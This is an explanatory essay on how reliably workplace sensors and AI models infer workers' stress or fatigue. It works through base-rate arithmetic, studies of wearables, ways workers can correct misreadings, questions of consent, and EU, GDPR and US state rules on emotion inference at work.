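Recent sleep, time awake and the hour of the day are a more sensible basis for a forecast. Employers know the hours they assign, so they can avoid some risky shifts without any sensor, but they don't know how well people sleep at home. For *I'm Not Right to Drive, but I Drove out the Gate*, Casey, Miles-Johnson and Stevens (2025) interviewed 36 Australian truck drivers and eight transport managers, some of whom described how sick or distressed children and partners disrupted drivers' sleep before a shift. The drivers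 could still comply with the law, which counts time away from a heavy truck as rest whether or not they sleep.

Deans and colleagues suggest that regulators could one day consider adjusting limits on driving hours to a driver's measured state, but only if wearable sensors are proven accurate in real-world use. Until then, an employer that let a driver continue past the limit because his eyes looked open would be relying on an unvalidated inference.

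Of the 44 people Casey and colleagues interviewed, 28 spoke positively about electronic monitors as a way to reduce fatigue risks, partly because managers could support drivers in real time. One driver liked that the records could hold the company to account. The monitors included speed trackers and electronic work diaries as well as eye cameras, so the figure doesn't measure support for cameras alone.

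An alert can't make up for lost sleep, and a driver may have strong reasons to ignore it. Two-thirds of the drivers in the study were paid by the kilometre, the trip or a similar measure, so stopping to rest could cost them money. A manager told the researchers that he could deal with fatigue if drivers phoned to explain what was wrong, but that those who feared for their jobs would come to work anyway.

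## From a score to a judgement about one worker

A model can do much better than chance and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. This happens when few people are in the state it is meant to detect, because the model then has many more chances to flag someone wrongly than correctly.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that 50 of a company's 1,000 workers (5%) are highly stressed today, and that the company's stress detector has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 40 of the 50. The detector's specificity, the share of the other workers it correctly leaves unflagged, is also 80%.

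| | Highly stressed | Not highly stressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 760 | 770 |

Only 40 of the 230 flags are right, or about 17%. A manager who spoke to everyone on the list would speak to 190 people flagged by mistake.

Bayes' rule divides the correct flags by all flags to give this share, the detector's precision. It shows how precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of people or moments in which the state is really present:

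share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Here that is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 0.17. For half the flags to be right at the same sensitivity, the detector could wrongly flag only 40 of the 950 other workers, which means a specificity of about 95.8%.

The 5% figure is realistic. In the large study by Booth and colleagues, fewer than 5% of daily stress reports were above the middle of the scale. The detector is probably more accurate than real ones. Booth and colleagues cite an eight-week study of 14 people at work in which the models detected 44% of the stressed cases, and only 25% of their flags were correct.

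A worker flagged by the invented detector is about three and a half times as likely to be highly stressed as one picked at random, but the chance is still small because few workers are highly stressed to begin with.

The same problem arises with lie detectors, as the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains. Suppose police test suspects, half of whom are guilty, with a test that catches half the liars. At the accuracy the report assumes, about 81% of those who fail are lying. If a security agency gives the same test to all its staff, and one in 1,000 is hiding something serious, only about 0.4% of those who fail are lying. The Council found that the base rate (the share of liars among those tested) mattered far more than the test's accuracy or its cut-off, and that this applied to any test of similar accuracy.

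A vendor can therefore make its flags look more accurate by defining stress more broadly. *How Many Times Do People Usually Experience Different Kinds of Stressors* (Neupane, Saha and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 2.9% of responses indicated high stress and another 11.4% moderate stress. If the invented detector kept the same sensitivity and specificity, about 11% of its flags would be right if only high stress counted, and 40% if moderate stress counted too. The paper also estimates that people experience an average of 5.39 stressors a day. A system that told every worker they had experienced something stressful that day would be useless, even though it would nearly always be right.

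Questionnaires have the same weakness. *The Ability of the Hopkins Symptom Checklist-5 to Identify Generalized Anxiety Disorder* compared a five-question checklist with a diagnostic interview in the general population. Out of every 100 people, 16 would score above the cut-off, but only three of those 16 would have an anxiety disorder or major depression. A doctor can follow up a high score with a proper assessment, but a manager who receives a stress flag usually has no second test.

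### Moving the cut-off

The company could flag only workers with very high scores, which would reduce false flags but miss more of the people who need help. The table shows this trade-off for the invented detector, assuming that the scores of stressed and other workers follow two bell curves of equal width.

| Cut-off | Stressed workers flagged, of 50 | Others flagged, of 950 | Share of flags that are right |
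|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 45 | 327 | 12% |
| Middle | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| High | 17 | 17 | 50% |

With the high cut-off, half the flagged workers are stressed, but the company misses 33 of the 50 stressed workers. Only a better detector could reduce both false flags and missed cases at once.

Some developers try to withhold doubtful alerts instead. *When Clean Signals Are Not Enough* (2026) tested a filter that does this on two sets of wearable data. It reduced false alerts from 29 to 27 in the first set and from 94 to 92 in the second. In the second set, withholding the same share of predictions at random removed more false alerts than the filter did.

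Another option is a separate cut-off for each person, which Neupane and colleagues used because stress scores vary widely between people for reasons such as their usual heart rate. If the system flags the top 5% of each person's readings, someone with a naturally fast pulse no longer gets most of the flags. But a worker with an easy job gets about as many flags as one close to collapse. Such a cut-off can help decide when to ask a person a question, but an employer can't use the number of flags to find out who is struggling.

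### What a correlation of 0.19 means for Ines

Vendors and researchers often report a correlation instead of sensitivity and specificity. Booth and colleagues' best main model had an average rank correlation of 0.19 with people's own stress reports. If we treat this as an ordinary correlation, the model accounts for about 4% (0.19 squared) of the variation in a person's daily stress.

Suppose Ines's score on Tuesday is two standard deviations above her own average. She would score at least that high on roughly one day in 44. With a correlation of 0.19 between score and stress, the best estimate of her stress is only 0.38 standard deviations above her average (0.19 × 2). If both measures follow a bell curve, she would be less stressed than usual on about 35% of days with such a score. The chance that Tuesday is among her most stressful 5% of days rises from 5% to about 10%.

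That makes Tuesday a slightly better day than most to ask how she is, but it is very weak evidence that she is overwhelmed. It is no evidence that she is more stressed than Tom, because the 0.19 measures only how well the model ranked each person's own days.

A weak model's estimates should also stay close to the average. Booth and colleagues' predictions covered a much narrower range than people's real answers and largely missed the high end. A product that regularly labels people "very stressed" on similar evidence must be stretching its estimates over a wider range or comparing people with something other than their reported stress.

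Better correlations would help less than one might expect. *Measuring affective state* describes models trained on the individual data of 16 PhD candidates, who wore Oura rings and shared phone data. The average correlation was 0.36 for arousal, meaning how activated the candidates said they felt. If a stress model did as well, a score two standard deviations above average would predict stress 0.72 standard deviations above average. If it flagged each person's highest 5% of scores, only about 17% of the flags would fall on that person's most stressful 5% of days.

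The correlations for arousal ranged from 0.16 to 0.69, so the same high score would deserve much more weight for some people than for others.

### Twenty days of flags

Most workplace systems produce a score every day, which gives them more chances to be wrong. Suppose a worker isn't highly stressed on any of 20 working days, and the invented detector's errors are independent, so a false flag on Monday doesn't make one on Tuesday more likely. The chance of no false flags is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, so the worker has about a 99% chance of at least one. To reduce this to 10%, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.5%.

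The company could reasonably respond by ignoring single flags and acting only when someone has at least ten in 20 days. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 workers are highly stressed throughout the period. If errors were independent, this rule would catch practically all of them and wrongly pick out only two or three of the other 950.

But a detector tends to make repeated errors about the same people. A worker with a heart condition has it every day, a baby can disturb a parent's sleep for months, and someone who splits the day around school hours does so all year. Suppose 95 of the 950 workers who aren't highly stressed have circumstances like these, and the detector wrongly flags each of them on 80% of days. It flags the other 855 on about 13% of days, so its overall specificity is still 80%. After 20 days, the rule would pick out the 50 stressed workers and nearly all of the 95. Only about 34% of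 the people on the list would be highly stressed, and the mistakes would look convincing because each had a long record of flags behind it. A personal baseline might help with the heart condition, but not with a new baby.

Medical screening shows this pattern. *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms* estimated that 18.2% of women would have at least one false positive after ten mammography visits. The estimate was 45.2% for women with a history of a breast lump and 17.2% for those without one.

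Smartwatch alerts also cluster. In *Real-time alerting system for COVID-19 and other stress events using wearable data*, Alavi, Bogu and colleagues (2021) compared people's resting heart rate each night with their own usual level. The system sent 12,186 red alerts, on about 12% of the days when there was no known COVID-19 infection. Among people who tested negative, runs of two or more alert days lasted 3.5 days on average, whereas independent errors at that rate would produce runs of little more than two days. This is partly because the system needed high readings on successive nights to send an alert. Whatever the cause, four alerts in a row give a manager less evidence than four independent alerts would.

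A detector can also miss the same person's stress repeatedly. *When Clean Signals Are Not Enough* describes a participant with 21 periods of real stress. The filter withheld the predictions for three of them, and the predictions for the other 18 were all wrong. If a detector fails like this for Tom, more data will make his employer more confident in the mistaken conclusion that he isn't stressed.

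### Using the results only for teams

Many of these problems seem to disappear if an employer looks only at group-level data. In *Sensing Wellbeing in the Workplace, Why and For Whom?*, one participant hoped that human resources staff could use company-wide patterns to find "a pathology in the organization that can be fixed". Another thought that if everyone was working overtime, the team might need an extra position.

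The arithmetic partly supports them. A company that knows a detector's error rates can estimate how many workers are stressed even if it can't tell which ones. For the invented detector, the formula is:

estimated share stressed = (share flagged − 0.20) / 0.60

The 0.20 is the share of unstressed workers the classifier flags, and the 0.60 is its sensitivity, 0.80, minus that share. If it flags 230 of 1,000 workers, the estimated share who are stressed is (0.23 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 5%, which matches the true share.

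Random errors make the estimate less certain, but if they are independent between workers, their effect shrinks with the square root of the number of people. The estimate would typically be off by about 13 percentage points for a team of 25, 7 for 100 people and 2 for 1,000. If the true figure were 5%, an estimate for a team of 25 would be almost useless.

Errors that affect everyone don't shrink as the group grows, even to 100,000 workers. Alavi and colleagues recorded 1.4 times as many red alerts over the winter holidays as at other times, possibly because of stress, alcohol or travel. If the invented detector's false flags rose by the same proportion, the company's estimate would rise from 5% to about 18% without anyone being more stressed. Management might then blame the end-of-year workload for a rise caused by alcohol or travel.

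Employers can avoid some shared errors by choosing their comparisons carefully. Suppose a company introduces meeting-free Fridays for half its teams, chosen at random, and compares the two halves' scores for the same month. A heatwave or a holiday would shift both sets of scores, so most of its effect would cancel out.

Overtime hours are a better basis for staffing decisions than a team stress score, because a manager can conclude from the hours that a team needs another person without inferring how anyone feels.

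### When a weak signal is useful

A signal that is usually wrong can be worth using if mistakes do little harm. The invented detector makes 4.75 false flags for each correct one, so acting on every flag is worthwhile only if the benefit of acting on a correct flag is more than 4.75 times the harm of acting on a false one. A private message asking Ines whether she would like a break could easily meet this condition, but taking her off a project she enjoys probably wouldn't.

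The wearer can also check a private prompt immediately. *Momentary Stressor Logging and Reflective Visualizations* (2024) tested a watch app with 122 people. Several times a day, when their bodies reacted, the app asked whether they were stressed and, if so, what the most likely cause was. Participants said they became more aware of what stressed them, and over 14 weeks they reported less intense and less frequent stress. The watch only had to pick a reasonable time to ask. Weekly charts of their answers may have helped as much as the timing of the questions.

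People seem willing to tolerate many false alarms under these conditions. *Ride, Track, and Recover* (2026) describes a pilot trial of a stress-detecting watch with US veterans. Seven of the 12 participants trusted the detector, while five questioned its accuracy or found it too sensitive. One said more than half the alarms were false. Most still found it beneficial, usually because it made them notice stressful moments. In the study by Alavi and colleagues, 73% of the people surveyed after receiving alerts found their frequency acceptable, and they could usually link the alerts to something unusual, such as a night of drinking.

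Booth and colleagues warn that even private prompts telling people they are stressed may add to their stress. It is also unclear how much detecting stress helps. Howe, Morshed and colleagues (2022), in *Design of Digital Workplace Stress-Reduction Intervention Systems*, followed 86 people for four weeks. Some scheduled stress-reduction exercises in advance, while others received prompts based on their detected stress levels. The second group completed significantly more exercises, but their stress didn't fall significantly more. An employer might therefore achieve much the same by letting workers choose when to take a break, without measuring their stress.

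## Who may use the inference, and how a worker can correct it

A wrong stress label does little harm if only the worker sees it, but she could lose a project if her manager sees it too. Suppose a system labels Ines highly stressed because of a presentation she enjoyed. She can dismiss the label, but her manager might give the next presentation to her colleague Tom to spare her the stress. Still, he knows her and could ask her first, so he has some chance of noticing the mistake.

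A human resources department is less likely to notice that a label is wrong. Its staff may never have met Ines, and they may read the label months later, when nobody remembers what happened that day. If software acts on the label automatically, for example by sending her fewer claims, she may notice only a smaller bonus and never learn that there was a label to dispute. *A Systematic Review of Biometric Monitoring in the Workplace* (Awumey, Das and Forlizzi, 2024) cites a news report that Canon Information Technology used cameras to let only happy employees into its offices. Someone misjudged by such a camera would find out immediately, but would have no way to correct the error except to smile for the camera.

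Failing to detect stress also matters more when others see the result. Tom can ignore his watch if it shows a calm score during a terrible month, but if human resources has a year of calm scores on file, it may use them to refuse his request for a lighter workload.

### What workers are willing to share

*Algorithmic Power or Punishment* (Das Swain, Gao and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 28 information workers, using hypothetical scenarios about systems that infer performance and wellbeing. The workers disagreed about which data was appropriate to use. Some saw no reason for a machine to sense things they wouldn't tell their supervisor. Others already knew what they did at work and wanted to learn how their sleep or commute affected their work.

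In Georgia Tech's *Examining the Boundaries of Using AI 'Sensing' to Understand Office Workers' Performance*, participants agreed more about what should happen after an inference. They felt strongly that workers should first have time to make changes and explain the circumstances, such as paternity leave that delays a project. They thought the system should pass the result to someone else who could help only later, if at all.

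Microsoft's researchers found that workers' willingness to share also depended on the recipient and the purpose. *Towards Successful Deployment of Wellbeing Sensing Technologies* (Suh, Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) describes four studies of a support agent that detects stress and suggests short exercises. The studies began with focus groups of 16 people, and later ones included the stress model by Morshed and colleagues and the trial by Howe and colleagues. Some participants would share meeting data with their manager, or stress levels with human resources "to promote wellbeing". Others would share stress levels with a medical provider they had chosen. A single consent form for "wellbeing data" would not let workers make these distinctions.

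The same account shows why people might want such a tool for themselves. Participants' stress fell by an average of 0.34 points on a five-point scale after an exercise. Both groups in the trial did exercises, so taking a short break might have caused some of the drop. Of those who had scheduled their exercises by hand, 77% wanted automatic prompts, and 70% of those who received prompts found them a good reminder. But people complained that frequent prompts broke their concentration, and they wanted their conversations with the chatbot kept private.

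Workers are more wary when the employer might use the results. Awumey and colleagues reviewed 129 papers on AI systems that monitor workers' bodies, faces or movements. Ninety-five discussed how developers build such systems, 34 how managers use them, and only 28 how workers experience them, with some papers in more than one group. The review is therefore better evidence of possible problems than of how common they are.

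One study in the review analysed 395 survey responses about AI that monitors emotions at work. Respondents feared that it would worsen bias related to race, gender, disability and mental health. Almost a third saw no benefit in any of the situations the researchers described, and some would consider hiding their emotions or quitting.

Such distrust can also prevent the use of safety equipment. Awumey and colleagues describe another study, in which nearly half of the construction workers surveyed at 15 California firms were unwilling to wear devices such as helmets that track attention. They worried that the devices would reveal health problems or measure their productivity. By contrast, the mining company BHP introduced helmets that use brain waves to detect fatigue, and the review cites a paper that describes the process as transparent and respectful of workers' concerns. An employer that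 promises to use a helmet only for safety has to make that promise believable, though these two cases don't show that openness alone explains the difference.

### Ways to catch a misreading

The simplest safeguard is to ask the worker before doing anything else. Participants in *Algorithmic Power or Punishment* wanted something close to this. For example, a company could show a flag only to the worker, who would have a week to dismiss it, explain it or ask for help. If the worker did nothing, the flag would disappear. The manager would hear about it only if the worker chose to tell them.

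Workers also need a way to correct the data itself. Suppose the software records Ines's visit to the flooded kitchen as 90 minutes of inactivity, and she adds a note that she was with a customer. If the software keeps the note but doesn't recalculate her productive hours, her monthly average will still be too low, and a manager who looks only at the average won't see her explanation. The correction has to change every score that depends on the error. The software should also record the change, so that Ines can check whether the company made it.

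A worker's correction can also be wrong. A worker may dismiss a stress flag because he fears losing a promotion, and a driver who says he is wide awake may be about to fall asleep. For stress, the company can usually accept the worker's answer, because it has little evidence that is better, and it can still offer help to everyone. For a driver, it makes more sense to allow a paid rest or use a reaction test than to rely on either the camera or the driver's own answer.

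Showing a score's uncertainty can discourage people from treating it as a fact. A manager who sees a red label reading "highly stressed" may act on it. The invented detector's flags were right only about 17% of the time, so an accurate label would read "probably not highly stressed, but more likely than average". Few managers would reorganise a team on that basis. In *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues, 2023), one participant suggested describing an algorithm's risks in something like a nutrition label, which workers could read before agreeing to use the algorithm.

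Managers also need to know what the data leaves out. In training, they could work through cases like Ines's evening e-mails and think of several explanations for a reading before they see the real one. But Awumey and colleagues point out that developers often can't clearly explain to managers what a deep learning model can and can't do. Training can't teach managers a model's limits if the vendor doesn't know them.

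Workers can find some errors more easily as a group. For *Can Workplace Tracking Ever Empower?* (2021), Holten Møller and colleagues worked with a large hospital whose employees wore sensor badges for two weeks. The researchers joined the team that analysed the data, then took the results back to the employees in workshops. They call this "collective sensemaking", meaning that workers contest what the tracking data seems to show.

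A workshop can reveal errors that no worker could correct alone. Suppose badges show that porters on one ward stand still for 20 minutes every morning. If one porter says he was waiting for a lift, it might sound like an excuse, but if six say so, the hospital may discover a problem with its lifts. Holten Møller and colleagues argue that researchers should add workers' insights from workshops to data-driven studies, partly to correct the imbalance of power between tracked workers and their employers. A workshop is a poor place to discuss one person's stress score, though, because colleagues would hear the explanation.

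Another design gives workers the data first. *SensorBadge* describes an optional wearable device for healthier offices, with tools that let workers collect and inspect their own data. A worker who notices that she always gets a headache in the same stuffy meeting room could show the facilities manager the air readings without sharing her pulse data.

### The price of a correction

All these safeguards depend on workers being able to speak freely or refuse to take part. Chowdhary and colleagues examined whether workers can do so in six focus groups with 15 people, including managers, AI developers, legal professionals and people with experience as union organisers. They asked participants to imagine Amellio, an app that collected data from a work computer and a wearable sensor and gave the worker insights about their wellbeing. In the scenario, managers encouraged workers to use the app but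 didn't require it.

Several participants still thought workers would feel pressure to agree, because they might not want to disappoint a manager or might fear for their jobs. One said that even if the data were encrypted, the company could see who had opened the app. Another thought it would be fine to offer the app to all employees, but not to single out one person. So showing scores only to the worker doesn't solve the problem of consent if the employer can see who uses the app.

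The researchers also proposed a meeting in which workers could raise concerns with their manager and a developer. One participant said workers would then have to reveal that they had concerns. Another had concerns about the app but wouldn't tell a manager, because doing so might reveal that they were autistic. The system may be especially likely to misread autistic workers, who would have to disclose their autism to explain why.

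Awumey and colleagues describe a similar problem in a wellness programme that didn't depend on sensors. In 2019, the AARP, an American organisation for older people, sued Yale University over a programme that required workers to share health data or pay $1,300 a year. One worker had to tell several people about her mastectomy to avoid the penalty.

Some workers would also have to explain themselves far more often than others. In the earlier example of repeated errors, the detector wrongly flagged workers with lasting circumstances, such as a heart condition or a new baby, on 80% of days. If the company asked for an explanation each time, such a worker would have to give 16 in 20 working days, while most of her colleagues would give fewer than three. Her explanations would also be the most private. A button that lets her reject a flag without giving a reason would avoid much of this, but only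 if managers didn't treat frequent rejections as suspicious.

Participants in the focus groups wanted to consent to individual features and to review their choices regularly. Those who had built AI systems doubted that this would always work, because withdrawing one source of data may make a model less accurate or stop it from working. A worker who refuses the webcam to protect her privacy could then receive worse inferences. The company should switch off any score that depends on the missing data instead of guessing its value.

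### The EU ban on inferring emotions at work

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, which the law firm Freshfields says includes facial expressions, posture, movements and typing patterns. Pulse data probably counts too, because the Act's definition of biometric data covers physiological characteristics.

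The Act's introductory text counts happiness, anger and excitement as emotions, but not physical states such as pain and fatigue, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains. A camera that detects a pilot's fatigue to prevent accidents therefore isn't inferring an emotion and doesn't need the safety exception.

Stress isn't on the list, but the European Commission addresses it in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which do not accept general monitoring of stress levels at work as a medical or safety use. The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly and excludes general wellbeing, so a system that uses biometric data to detect burnout or depression at work remains prohibited, according to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, as the German regulator,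 the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*. A court could take a different view, but an employer that buys a stress-detecting camera to improve wellbeing can't safely rely on the exceptions.

Under the guidelines, whether a system is allowed also depends on who sees the results. For example, the Commission says a call centre may not use webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' emotions. It would allow such a system purely for personal training if the results never reached human resources staff and couldn't affect the person's assessment or promotion. Some tools that serve only the worker may therefore be allowed, but there is no general exemption for wellness apps.

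Since the ban depends on the type of data, it can treat similar claims differently. It would cover software that infers distress from the rhythm of Ines's typing, but not software that infers the same distress from the words in her e-mails, because written text isn't biometric data (*EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*, by the law firm CMS). ActivTrak's burnout label also appears to fall outside the ban, because it depends on hours. A fixed rule like this may not count as an AI system under the Act at all.

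### High-risk systems and the postponed duties

An AI system that the ban does not cover may still be "high-risk" under the Act. This category includes systems that employers use to decide on promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits, or to monitor and evaluate performance. Providers will have to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, state it in the instructions and make human oversight possible. Employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using one of these systems.

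These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Employment systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The regulation didn't postpone the ban on inferring emotions or the general transparency duties. Under the transparency duties, which have applied since August 2026, people must be told when an emotion recognition system is used on them, so an employer can't secretly run even a lawful medical or safety system.

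### Data protection, platform work and US states

Workers in the EU can already dispute a score, without waiting until 2027. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires employers to keep personal data accurate, and lets people see their data, correct it and add a statement if it is incomplete. In guidance on profiling, European data protection authorities have said that the right to correction covers the score as well as the data behind it. In principle, Ines could ask her employer to correct both the 90 minutes of "inactivity" and the label "disengaged", but the employer may reply that the label correctly records what the software calculated. She therefore has a better chance if she can point to a specific error in the data.

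An accurate inference can still break the GDPR. The employer needs a legal basis for collecting the data, and stricter rules apply to information about health, which could include a burnout score. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, considers it unlikely that most employees can freely consent to monitoring. Its predecessor concluded in a 2017 opinion on data processing at work that an employer who gives workers fitness trackers should not receive their health data, even if the workers consent or another company provides only a summary. Under that view, Ines could use a ring her employer paid for, but the employer couldn't look at a team average.

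The EU's Platform Work Directive is stricter than the AI Act about emotion data, but it covers only people who work through digital labour platforms, such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers. Platforms may not use automated monitoring or decision systems to process any data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. Unlike the AI Act's ban, this applies to text as well as biometric data, and it has no medical or safety exception. A human must decide whether to close a worker's account, and workers can ask for a review of important decisions and get an answer within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so a worker's rights may still depend on whether their country met the deadline.

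Some US states have narrower rules. In California, workers at companies covered by the state's privacy law have had the right since 2023 to correct inaccurate personal information, which includes inferences about their psychological trends, behaviour or abilities. New York requires private employers to notify new employees in writing if they monitor e-mail, phone or internet use. Illinois requires a written release before a company scans a person's face geometry, but an employer can make signing it a condition of the job, which denies workers the free choice that Chowdhary and colleagues' participants wanted. Since January 2026, Illinois has also required employers to tell workers when they use AI for decisions such as promotion and discipline, and has prohibited them from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect in those decisions.

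The table separates rules that help with wrong inferences from those that apply even if the inference is correct.

| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | Does accuracy matter? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: ban on inferring emotions from biometric data at work | In force | No, a correct inference is also banned |
| AI Act: accuracy of high-risk employment systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| AI Act: telling workers about high-risk systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 | No |
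| GDPR: keeping data accurate and correcting it | In force | Yes |
| GDPR: legal basis and limits on health data | In force | No |
| Platform Work Directive: ban on processing emotional data | Deadline for national laws has passed | No |
| Platform Work Directive: review of decisions | Deadline for national laws has passed | Partly, because a review can also find other faults |
| California: right to correct personal information | In force | Yes |
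| New York: notice of electronic monitoring | In force | No |
| Illinois: written release for face scans | In force | No |

### Whether employers should make these inferences

The benefits of these systems are an argument for giving workers control over them instead of banning them. Participants in the Microsoft studies said the support agent could help them calm down before a situation got worse. Awumey and colleagues, who list many harms, also accept that responsible monitoring can contribute to health and safety. A complete ban, meant to stop some employers from misusing the tool, could also take it away from workers who want it.

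Opponents reply that better accuracy would make some harms worse. With a perfect stress detector, a manager would learn what Tom had decided to keep to himself, and no correction procedure could help Tom because there would be no error to correct. The purpose of the monitoring can also change after workers have agreed to it. One study in the review by Awumey and colleagues examined 86 patents for emotion recognition at work and found that they described uses such as laying off underperforming employees and promoting those who were cheerful with customers.

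Inferring stress can also distract an employer from its causes. Suh and colleagues distinguish changing the organisation from helping individuals who are already stressed. Their support agent does the latter, and some of the people they interviewed compared such tools to band-aids. If a claims department has too few assessors, breathing exercises may help Ines get through the afternoon, but they won't reduce the number of claims she has to assess.

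The evidence supports the opponents when a manager or human resources department would receive stress scores for named individuals, because the scores are too weak to justify decisions about one person and workers may have to give up their privacy to correct them. The opponents object mainly to what the employer would know. That objection has much less force when workers choose the tool, keep the results and can stop using it without anyone noticing, and in those cases the evidence supports the other side.

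Workers can also use data to pressure the employer. Data & Society's *Challenging Worker Datafication* (2023) lists workers' own use of data and workplace bargaining among responses to surveillance. Ines and her colleagues could combine their records of working hours and ask for another assessor without showing anyone their heart rates.
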